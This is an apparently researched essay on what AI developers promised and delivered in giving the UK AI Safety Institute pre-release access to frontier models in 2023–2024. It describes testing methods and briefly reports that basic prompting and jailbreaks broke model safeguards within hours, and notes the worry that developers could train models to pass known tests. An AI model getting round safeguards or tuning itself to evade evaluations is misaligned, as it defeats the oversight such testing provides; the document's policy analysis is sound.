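# Early access to AI models for the UK AI Safety Institute: what was promised and what was delivered, 2023–2024

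## The UK institute and what access before release means

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Part of its work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing models before their developers release them to the public. The institute does not build such models, so it needs developers to give it access. In 2023 they appeared to agree. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access". In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced that a larger group of companies would work with governments to test new models before release. By April 2024 journalists were reporting that most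 of the leading developers had released, or were about to release, models that the institute had not tested.

Whether that record amounts to a broken promise depends partly on what the institute could insist on, and partly on what counts as access.

### Origin, names and powers

The institute grew out of a team that Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" usually refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). It had £100 million in funding and was chaired by Ian Hogarth. On 26 October, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the UK would set up a safety institute, and a week later, on the second day of the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce became that institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation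 and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, while the department kept the Taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services. Ministers expected a new generation of models in 2024. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to set up the means to test those models, including open-source ones, before they launched.

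On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's second change of name, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also said, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". This was not quite right, because the institute had published a study of bias in careers advice a year earlier. In that study, a model recommended diplomacy to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time and to the same teenager with poorer parents 13% of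 the time. But chemical, biological and cyber misuse had been among the institute's concerns from the start, so the new name changed little for pre-deployment testing.

In 2023 and 2024 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was not a regulator, and the department said at the launch that the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The department also acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. The companies had made their June pledge to the institute's predecessor, the Taskforce, and the department said only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

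No law obliges a developer to submit a model. Oliver Ilott, a former director of the institute, told a standards summit that developers cooperated because they wanted to learn of problems in their models, and that the institute had no regulatory power to compel them, MLex reported. His explanation is plausible, since developers get a free examination by specialists, but that motive can fade or give way to other pressures. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model named Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws, and the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, it did not supply it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models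 from UK's AI Security* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his reply when asked how long the arrangement would hold, which was that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Successive governments have discussed giving the state legal powers over such testing.

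### Why a government would test before release

Sunak's main argument was about independence. In his October speech he said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations that built it, which had incentives to compete to build the best models fastest, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had served as Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a more concrete version of the argument six days after it ended, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible, but possible only because OpenAI then had no serious rival selling a chatbot. He expected the commercial pressure to release the next version early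 to be very large. Also, no one outside the companies, including governments, could check the results of their internal tests.

Another argument is that testers must know what would help someone planning a biological attack before they can judge whether a model provides it, and much of that knowledge is secret. Clifford told the committee that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately, and the department took the same view at the launch. Companies do hire biologists and security researchers, so the claim is strongest for the narrow class of threats on which the state holds classified information.

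These two arguments would justify government testing at any time. The case for testing before release is that a model's abilities can be surprising and its release irreversible. Clifford pointed out that neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do in a particular field until it was built. Performance in a field can also improve quickly. In early measurements, the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

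A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to a problem discovered late by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the service. It cannot do so once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can run and alter the model. Clifford told MPs that opponents of open release make this argument, while advocates value transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. A later Commons committee heard evidence that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Testing such a model after release can inform the public, but the developer cannot reliably withdraw it if the test finds a problem.

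A test by the institute does not show that a model is safe. In its approach to evaluations of February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a "secondary check" and warned that its evaluations were not comprehensive. It had about two dozen researchers at the time and acknowledged that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models based on how widely accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated from rough signs such as the computing power used in training. The lack of a test therefore does not prove that a developer refused access, since the institute may have chosen to test other models instead. In May 2024, *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide adequate assurance that systems were safe.

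### What "access" can mean

The word covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what they let a tester find out.

After a model's release, the institute can examine it much as any customer can. It does so regularly, both to see how models behave in use and to have a baseline for judging new ones. Only access before release gives the developer a chance to act on the findings before the public has the model. A statement that the institute has "tested" a model can refer to testing before or after release.

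Access also takes different technical forms. In a chat window, a person types questions and reads replies, one conversation at a time. A programming interface lets the tester's software send questions in bulk and connect the model to tools, so that the model can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision. The institute's agent tests are often security exercises in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Most people use it for harmless purposes, but it can also improve a model's skill in a dangerous field or weaken its safeguards.

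Those safeguards make capabilities harder to measure. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and when a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard works against that wording but not whether the model can answer the question. Testers can try to trick the model into answering. In work with the company Faculty AI before the Bletchley summit, the institute found that basic prompting broke some models' safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. But these attempts take up testing time, and a tester who gets a poor answer this way cannot be sure whether the model could have given a better one. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, removes most of this uncertainty.

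Having a model's weights is the deepest form of access, because a tester can then run the model on its own machines and retrain it at will. The British government did not ask for the weights in 2023. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the tests the government had in mind did not need them, and that as a general principle governments should have a model "in whatever mode it will be made available to the public". By that principle, government should be able to test through a chatbot if the public will get a chatbot, should fine-tune the model if customers will be able to, and must test the full model if the developer plans to publish the weights.

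Clifford presented this as a minimum, and it is weak as a permanent standard because the public form of a model changes. A developer may launch a model as a chatbot and add fine-tuning or web search months later, and users find ways around safeguards that held on launch day. By October 2024 the institute was asking for more than the public would get. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that evaluators needed the helpful-only version alongside the version meant for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a fine-tuning interface. The institute also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's testing staff, before and during the work, and access to their internal results. Some developers later provided much of this. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that by October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had given government testers documentation, non-public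 tools and details of their safeguards as well as models.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually log every question put to it. This is awkward for a government tester because the questions may reveal what the state knows about a weapon or an attack, and a developer that has seen the test could train the next model to pass it. Clifford told MPs that the agreements with companies provided for "logging-free access", meaning that the institute's inputs would not go into any future version of a model. Later in the same hearing he described the access agreements with the three June companies as still under negotiation, so it is unclear how much of this was already in force. The institute's 2024 paper names non-logging guarantees as one way to protect the integrity of its tests.

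Developers worry about giving early access because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and a tester may learn how to defeat its safeguards. To reassure them, the institute restricts each exercise to a named list of staff and gives every major company and pre-deployment test a code name.

Finally there is the length of the testing window. The institute's October 2024 paper sorts tests into tiers, which it calls a work in progress:

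- Light, automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once the institute has checked and written up the results.
- Standard tests add manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. They involve full teams of experts and sometimes human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search.

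A worrying result in one tier is meant to trigger the next. To save time, the institute designs its tests and outlines its report before the model arrives.

### The same model, handed over twice

Suppose a developer gives the institute access to a new model through a chat window three days before launch. Experts can try known tricks against the safeguards, and may well break them on the first afternoon. They cannot easily run large automated question sets or agent tests, which need a programming interface. Even with one, they would run out of time, because the lightest tier of testing takes one to two weeks from start to finished report. If the model refuses to discuss a nerve agent, they will struggle to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. If they find a serious problem on the third day, the developer will hear about it on the eve of the launch.

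The developer might instead hand over the same model six weeks before launch, through a programming interface that allows fine-tuning. The automated and standard tests would together take two to four weeks, leaving two to four weeks for an elevated examination if the early results called for one. The testers could train the model on specialist questions and answers and measure how much its performance improved, which would give a better idea of what a determined and well-funded user could get out of it. The developer would have time to strengthen a safeguard, and the institute might have time to attack it again.

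A company could truthfully describe either handover as early access. But six weeks before launch, the final model may not exist. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model close enough to the one the developer will release, but in October 2024 it still considered how close a proxy must be to be an open scientific problem.

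## What the developers promised in June 2023 and at Bletchley Park

The public heard of the June and November promises mainly from Sunak, his ministers and his officials. A short statement from the Bletchley summit lists companies as well as governments among its participants, and its wording is much more cautious than the ministers' accounts of it.

### The June pledge

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Downing Street. On 12 June he opened London Tech Week, an industry event, with a speech that mostly promoted Britain as a place to build technology companies. He also announced that the three developers had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He said the access would help officials build better evaluations and understand the opportunities and risks of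 the systems.

Sunak said firmly that three named companies had "committed" to "early or priority access", but that phrase leaves much less certain what they had committed to provide. Early access most naturally means access before a model's public release, but priority access could fairly describe higher usage limits for officials on a model already on sale, or answers to their technical questions ahead of other customers'. Because Sunak said "or", a developer that offered only that kind of priority access would have kept to the letter of what he announced.

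He spoke of "models" without specifying which ones. The word could cover every future model, only the most capable, or products such as GPT-4 that customers could already buy. He did not set a minimum period of access before launch or say whether officials would get only a chat interface or deeper access.

Sunak also tied the pledge to research, placing it in the first of three parts of his plan, "cutting edge safety research here in the UK", alongside the £100 million for the Taskforce. Researchers can build much of an evaluation using a model that is already public, and the speech did not mention testing models before their release. By 26 October, pre-release testing had become part of his public case. He told an audience at the Royal Society that his "ultimate goal" was an international approach in which partners would work together to make sure that AI systems were safe before release.

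Even so, an ordinary listener in June would probably have understood that the government would see new models before the public did. The Next Web's headline, *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), includes only the "early" half of the phrase. The article, published a week after the speech, noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share. It said that working closely with the developers could give Britain an advantage in evaluating their systems before any European law required openness, but warned that without a legal framework of its own, the government might let the companies shape the approach to the safety of their own products.

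In his October speech Sunak claimed that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", which he called unique in the world. Two weeks later Clifford gave MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a more qualified account. He said the three "leading frontier labs" had agreed over the summer to give the Taskforce access to their models, but the agreements setting the terms were still "being negotiated". He called these "very complex documents" because they touched on commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. For the moment, he said, the government was getting models in the form the public would have, without the weights.

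Sunak's and Clifford's accounts are compatible if the developers were already letting officials use their models in some form while both sides worked on the formal terms. They are harder to reconcile if "privileged access" meant access to unreleased models. On 13 December, half a year after the pledge, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had evaluated "some of the previous models" but not the next generation, because those models were not ready.

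### The session of 2 November

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which describes the risks of advanced AI in general terms. The testing deal with companies is separate from the declaration and came out of a smaller meeting on the second day. Sunak chaired that meeting and invited only "like-minded" governments and a group of AI developers.

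China was not at that meeting. Some reporters took its absence as a sign of disagreement, which Clifford denied. He told MPs that the organisers had always planned a session without China because it concerned "quite intrusive safety testing" and suited countries with a history of cooperating on security. There was also little for China to discuss, since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and western ones did not serve customers inside it. The Chinese minister instead attended a parallel session led by Donelan, where governments agreed on a scientific report about AI.

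The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), subtitled a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", is the host's summary of what Sunak's session concluded. It has no signatures, but it opens with a list of participants, including ten names from industry: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Clifford told the committee that the government had invited nine developers and that all nine had signed up. The statement has ten names because it lists Google DeepMind separately from its owner, Google. Clifford's nine were the "White House seven", which had given the US government voluntary safety commitments earlier in the year, plus Mistral, a young French company that favours open models, and "X". He evidently meant xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is the name in the statement. Later in the hearing he referred to "seven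 very large corporations" that had to give access for testing, which may have been a slip back to the White House list. Infosecurity Magazine reported a deal with eight companies but named nine, all those in the statement except xAI. Counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company again explains the difference.

Clifford expected the group to grow. He thought any company should join the agreement "or something like it" if it worked so close to the frontier that it could not know a system's capabilities while training it.

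### The statement and the announcements

Sunak described the session's result to delegates the same afternoon in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government's press office summarised it in a release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Clifford explained it to MPs on 8 November. A day later, the department reported on the summit in a written statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The accounts differ on what the companies had done and what the UK institute could expect from them.

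| Account | The companies' part | The UK institute's part |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, testing statement, 2 November | "Recognised the importance" of collaborating with governments on tests | Will build a process in time to assess the next generation of models |
| Sunak, closing speech, 2 November | Reached a "landmark agreement" on testing before release, and agreed to "deepen" the UK's access | Will work to be ready to assess the next models before deployment |
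| UK government, press release, 2 November | Agreed "a plan" for testing before and after deployment | Will play "a vital role in leading this work" |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clifford's evidence, 8 November | Agreed to work with governments on tests before releasing their next models | Negotiates access agreements with the three June companies |
| UK Parliament, written statement, 9 November | Made "commitments" to work with the institute to allow testing before deployment | Will conduct safety testing and research |

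The testing statement is the weakest of these. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing together governments and "actors developing AI within their countries" to collaborate on testing. They announced a shared objective of supporting public trust, acknowledged a list of responsibilities, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The words "agree", "commit" and "access" do not appear in the text. Under the statement, developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct" safety testing, which they could do with their own staff. No company undertook in it to give a model to any government, or therefore to the British institute.

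Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but only for frontier models "developed within their countries". "Seeing that" evaluations happen does not require a government to carry them out, and it could leave the work to a private laboratory. The restriction to models developed at home matters more for Britain. Of the companies present, the obvious British case was Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. On this wording, the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would fall to the American government, and Mistral's to the French. Governments planned to share results, if they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be deployed, so Britain could still learn how those models performed, but from tests that someone else had run.

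The same paragraph of the statement contains two qualifications. Governments may work with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which describes Britain and the United States well. The arrangement is also "without prejudice" to any government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models in use in its territory. A British official could therefore argue that the UK had a legitimate interest in testing an American model before it reached British users. But this argument would not oblige the developer to supply the model, and an American developer could cite the same paragraph to justify dealing with Washington first. Meta later made a similar argument.

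Clifford described the scope differently from the published wording, which points to the country of development. He told MPs that the session was about countries working with "companies that operate in their jurisdictions". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all operated in Britain, so his version would bring their models within the UK's reach.

Clifford's version has a practical argument in its favour. The participants were discussing models due in 2024, and the United States had only just announced that it would create a safety institute. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, still referred to it as something the Americans "may create". If each government had waited to test its own country's models, most of the new models might have arrived before an American institute was ready to test them. But the phrase about developing AI "within their countries" appears twice,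 in the opening sentence and in the paragraph on governments, so it is unlikely to be careless drafting. I am therefore reluctant to read Clifford's version into a text that differs from it on this point.

In his closing speech, Sunak said that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He added that the partnership rested on "a series of principles", which describes the statement fairly, although "agreement" is a stronger word than any in it. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", but nothing in the statement supports this claim.

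Sunak's claim about deeper access was the only one that contained a specific promise to Britain. It is puzzling because a company can only deepen access that it already gives, and Sunak did not explain what privileged access Meta, Amazon or Mistral had provided since June, when he had named three other developers. Reporters disagreed about which companies he meant. Quartz applied the claim to leading companies "including" OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection, while Infosecurity Magazine applied it to every company in the statement except xAI.

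The press release mixes strong and weak verbs. At the top, governments and companies "agree a plan". Further down, they have "recognised" that both have a crucial role in testing, and have agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. The release omits the limit to models developed in a government's own country, so a journalist relying on it alone would not have known about that limit. City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* opened by saying that the British government would test new models before release. *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, another news report from the summit, is closer to the text, saying that the two sides agreed only "on the principle" of rigorous assessment before and after deployment.

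Clifford's evidence is harder to dismiss as publicity, because he had spent ten weeks preparing the summit and was answering questions from MPs. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. This is narrower in one way than the statement, which also covers risks to society, but it is a much firmer promise. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford replied that the statement from the second day showed that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The statement does not say this. He may have been reporting what companies had told him in the negotiations, or remembering the statement as stronger than it was.

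When Butler pressed him on who controlled access, Clifford said the arrangement was "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government believed they were entering into it in good faith, as a continuation of the work begun over the summer. Britain therefore could not enforce the deal, but Clifford's answer implies that he thought there was one, because a company can only renege on something it has agreed to.

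On the day of the announcement, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) described it as unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, but Bracknell News reported that it was "currently voluntary". According to the same report, Sunak thought that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, but that it was better for now to move quickly without laws. In the government's own press release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

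The department's written statement to Parliament of 9 November comes closer than any of the other texts to a promise of model access for the UK institute. According to the statement, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and the UK "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance to work with the Institute" to allow testing before deployment. The statement deserves more weight than a line in a speech because the ministerial code obliges ministers to give Parliament accurate information. But it is the government's report of what others had promised, and it does not quote the commitments or name the companies that made them.

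Donelan repeated the claim in December. The MP Graham Stringer told her that academics at Harvard worried about the libertarian outlook of the people running technology companies. She rejected the description and offered as proof that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow testing before deployment. She also cited the agreement when the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked about an AI bill. She said that passing a law took about a year and that the next models would arrive within six months, so the government had taken "tangible action now". Ministers were thus relying on the Bletchley agreement partly in place of a law, at least for the first new generation of models.

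### Whether there was a promise to break

The argument over what the companies had promised began in earnest in April 2024, when Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that works on AI risks, covered the story in its newsletter under the heading "AI Labs Fail to Uphold Safety Commitments to UK AI Safety Institute". It originally wrote in the opening sentence that the labs had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" the previous November.

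Readers of the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, questioned this. One could find no good source for the commitment and suspected that it had emerged through retelling, but had also heard no denial from people at the companies. Another went through Sunak's remarks and the press release and concluded that there had probably been some "verbal or handshake agreement". This commenter thought the companies had violated the spirit of the agreement, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. A sceptical commenter replied that the supposed agreement was probably just the summit's session on safety testing, whose published outcome was "devoid of specific commitments". Someone then asked why, in that case, no company had said so when reporters asked for comment. The Center for AI Safety changed the opening of its newsletter,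 which now attributes the commitment to Sunak's announcement.

The sceptics are right about the testing statement, and the companies' own words from that day support them. The UK government published quotations from seven companies when it launched the institute, and no company offered access to a model in them. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with the Institute" on the science of measuring risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely". Brad Smith of Microsoft and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services used the word "committed", but only about supporting the institute and collaborating with government. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was the most specific. He said Meta would help to develop "effective and workable benchmarks to evaluate models", which it could do without submitting an unreleased model for testing.

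But the sceptical case concerns only the published outcome of one session. The June pledge was separate, with three named developers and the verb "committed". A promise can also be oral. Clifford's account of complicated access agreements under negotiation suggests that at least those three developers had gone beyond polite expressions of support, since they would have had little reason to negotiate terms for access they didn't intend to give. The negotiations were unfinished, though, and a developer that is still bargaining over when and how it will hand over a model has not yet promised to do so on any particular terms.

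The opposing argument is that the companies knew what ministers were announcing and did not correct it. They had the opportunity to know, since Sunak referred in his closing speech to "the companies here today", and the press release containing his claim of a "historic agreement" also quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies' public relations staff very probably read the coverage.

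The companies' silence is weak evidence that they accepted Sunak's version of what was agreed. His announcement that governments and companies would "work together on testing" was general enough for an executive to accept sincerely without taking it to mean sending every new model to London before launch. A company would also have had good reasons not to contradict a prime minister at his own summit while it was negotiating with his officials. Silence about the department's written statement is stronger evidence, because that statement was specific about the institute and about testing before deployment. Even so, a company that disagreed could have written to the department privately, and outsiders might not know. If a company had not agreed to such testing and did nothing to correct the statement, it bears some of the responsibility for what people came to believe.

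Later accounts of the promise differed. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release. This account added Microsoft to the three companies Sunak had named in June and changed "early or priority access" to access before release. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, dated the promise to the summit itself, where it said companies "such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind" had "agreed to government testing". The AI Safety Institute, publishing as UK AISI, referred simply to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". If all three had worked from one document that set out terms, they would probably have agreed on who had promised what and when. Such differences would be expected if they relied on ministers' summaries and conversations.

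The most likely explanation is that the companies gave ministers a general assurance that they would cooperate with testing before release, and left the terms to agreements that were not finished when the announcements came. That would explain why Clifford was confident, why the statement was worded cautiously and why the companies did not protest. It also means that the charge of a broken promise is stronger against some companies than others. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, there is the June pledge as well as Bletchley. If one of them withheld a new model until launch, it would be going against the plain meaning of "early access", though perhaps not of "priority access". The case against Meta, Microsoft or Amazon depends on Bletchley alone, where the published text assigned the testing of American models to the American government.

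## The 2024 reports that models had not been supplied

Ministers' accounts of the promises leave room to argue about what each developer owed the institute. The question of what the institute had received before release is simpler, but few people could answer it. Most of those who did so between February and May 2024 either had work to defend or spoke anonymously.

### The government's claims in February and March

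Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February, in his third progress report as chair, *AI Safety Institute*, that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies." As chair he would have known what his staff were testing. He also had an interest in showing progress, because the institute was only eight months old, counting its time as the Taskforce, and he was using the report to recruit researchers. Readers would naturally assume from the plural "companies" that at least two had supplied unreleased models. But he named no company or model, and "started" could describe very little work.

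Within three days the Financial Times had reported that developers were uneasy about the tests. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), a China Daily article on the report, describes the newspaper's sources as people "familiar with the process". They said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster. Sources close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged a developer to change or delay a product because of the results. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item from The Verge on the same report, names the companies asking for answers as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

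People close to a company would know what it was asking for, but not necessarily what its rivals had handed over. The companies' questions suggest that the testing process was still taking shape, since a developer that had been through several tests would have had some idea how long they took. The Verge also reported that the institute had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones "like Gemini Ultra from Google". Gemini Ultra is the only unreleased model named in either account, and Politico later described its developer as the exception.

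A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers", and welcomed "ongoing access to the most capable AI models for pre-deployment testing". "Ongoing" implies that at least one company was already giving access, but the spokesperson did not say which. As a rebuttal of the companies' complaints, Gale also quoted a LinkedIn post in which Hogarth wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley to government testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". Hogarth had used the same sentence in his progress report of 5 February, so he had not written it to answer the companies' questions, and it did not address them.

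HM Treasury's *Spring Budget 2024* (2024), published on 6 March, said that the institute had carried out the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models before and after release". The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), a press release issued the following day, attributed the claim to the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt. It added that the UK therefore had "the most advanced capability of any country" in understanding how to use AI safely, which does not follow from being the first government to test the models.

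Neither Hunt nor the Treasury tests models, so they must have got the information from the institute or its parent department. The Budget therefore repeats the institute's own claim, through a more senior politician, and is not independent evidence for it. The phrase "frontier AI models before and after release" is also ambiguous. It could mean that several models were tested at both stages, or that one was tested before its release and others after theirs.

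Hogarth clarified this in May. In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he recalled the chancellor's announcement and explained that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". This describes one model, whereas in February he had written of models from several companies. He did not rule out others, and one is enough to support at least the Budget claim.

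### What Politico reported in April

In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute early access. In passages of the story that readers copied into online discussions, Politico wrote that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and that neither had let the institute test them first, "according to four people close to the matter". It also wrote that Anthropic had released its latest models in March and had "yet to allow" the institute to test any model before release. The Center for AI Safety summarised the story in its newsletter and added that only Google DeepMind had given access before release.

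"Close to the matter" could describe an official, a company employee or an outside adviser. Four such people might be independent witnesses or colleagues who had heard the same thing at the same meeting. An OpenAI employee would know what OpenAI had supplied but probably not what Meta had, so people who could speak about both companies are more likely to have worked in or near the British government. If so, they were well placed to know what the institute had received, but they may also have hoped that publicity would push the companies to cooperate.

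Remarks by named executives also support the finding for two of the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how testing before release might be done. Nick Clegg of Meta said his company's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither said outright that his company had withheld a model, but their answers would have been odd if the British institute had already tested one. The accounts of the story contain no comparable remark from OpenAI, so the finding about OpenAI depends on the four unnamed people.

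The finding was narrower than many later versions of it. According to the story, only Anthropic had already released a new model without testing by the institute. OpenAI and Meta had not yet launched theirs, and either could in principle still have provided one before launch. The story also covered only four of the nine companies that had attended the testing session at Bletchley, so it does not show what Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI had done.

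### The evidence against it

A few weeks before the AI summit in Seoul that May, Donelan told MPs that the institute "is testing both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. She was responding to a charge that the government had been too slow on safeguards for advanced AI. As technology secretary, she could have asked the institute exactly which models it had received, but her statement would be accurate even if only one developer had given early access.

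Hogarth had the best opportunity to correct the story. In his May report for the UK AI Safety Institute, he wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and promised to share more in due course. That phrase could describe a company that was still negotiating the terms of access. If several developers had supplied unreleased models, he could have said so without naming them, as he had seemed to do in February. He may have been bound to secrecy by May, but only by an obligation that had not applied in February.

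Hogarth's description of the Bletchley agreement had also become milder. In February he wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". In May he wrote that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which would cover helping to design tests. Later in the May report he still called it "the testing agreement at Bletchley", so the change may have been accidental.

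At the same time, the institute published its first test results, from an April exercise on five models that were already public. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that all five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and that several showed knowledge of chemistry and biology comparable to that of someone with a PhD. The institute declined to say whose models they were. It could have run such tests as an ordinary customer, so the results do not show what developers had supplied before release.

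The most direct but least reliable contradiction of Politico's story comes from a commenter on an online forum. The commenter wrote that people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic (the commenter did not say which) had said privately that the story was "very wrong". According to these people, Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release, but they could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

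This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, without a model or date. People at the institute and at a developer that had just received bad publicity both had reasons to play the story down. Their explanation is still plausible, because under the institute's secrecy rules even a well-connected person might not know about a test under way. Politico's four sources could therefore have said in good faith that OpenAI had supplied nothing. The need for secrecy largely ends when a model is released, though, and a developer can then say that the institute examined it. Until one does, the comment is a reason to be cautious about the word "only" in Politico's finding, but it isn't strong enough evidence to reject the rest.

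### Which statements can be true together

Most of the statements fit one sequence of events. Google DeepMind may have given the institute a model before release, which the institute tested early in 2024. The institute may also have tested already-public models from various companies while it was still discussing terms with the other developers. In that case, the Treasury and Donelan were right about testing before and after release, Hogarth was right in May about one model and "real engagement", and Politico's sources were right too.

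Hogarth's February announcement is harder to reconcile with this version of events. It would be true only if "models from leading AI companies" meant everything the institute was testing at the time, including products already on sale. The Verge's summary of the Financial Times report, which mentions existing models and access to Gemini Ultra, gives some support to this reading. But "pre-deployment testing" poorly describes tests on a product already on sale, and the sentence would have misled most readers.

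It is also possible that a company outside Politico's four, such as Microsoft, had supplied a model. Hogarth's plurals would then be literally accurate, and Politico would still be right about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The claim that only Google DeepMind had given access would be true only among those four. There is no direct evidence for this. Microsoft was among the companies questioning the institute about its procedures in February, but a company might do that before handing over a model, while waiting for results, or without intending to take part.

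The forum comment and the Politico story can both be right only if they describe different moments. Politico reported that OpenAI had not granted access and that Anthropic had "yet to allow" such tests, so if either company was already sharing an unreleased model, the story was wrong about that company. Reporters often spend weeks on a story, and a company might have begun to share a model after the sources had spoken. Politico's account would then have been out of date by the time it was published.

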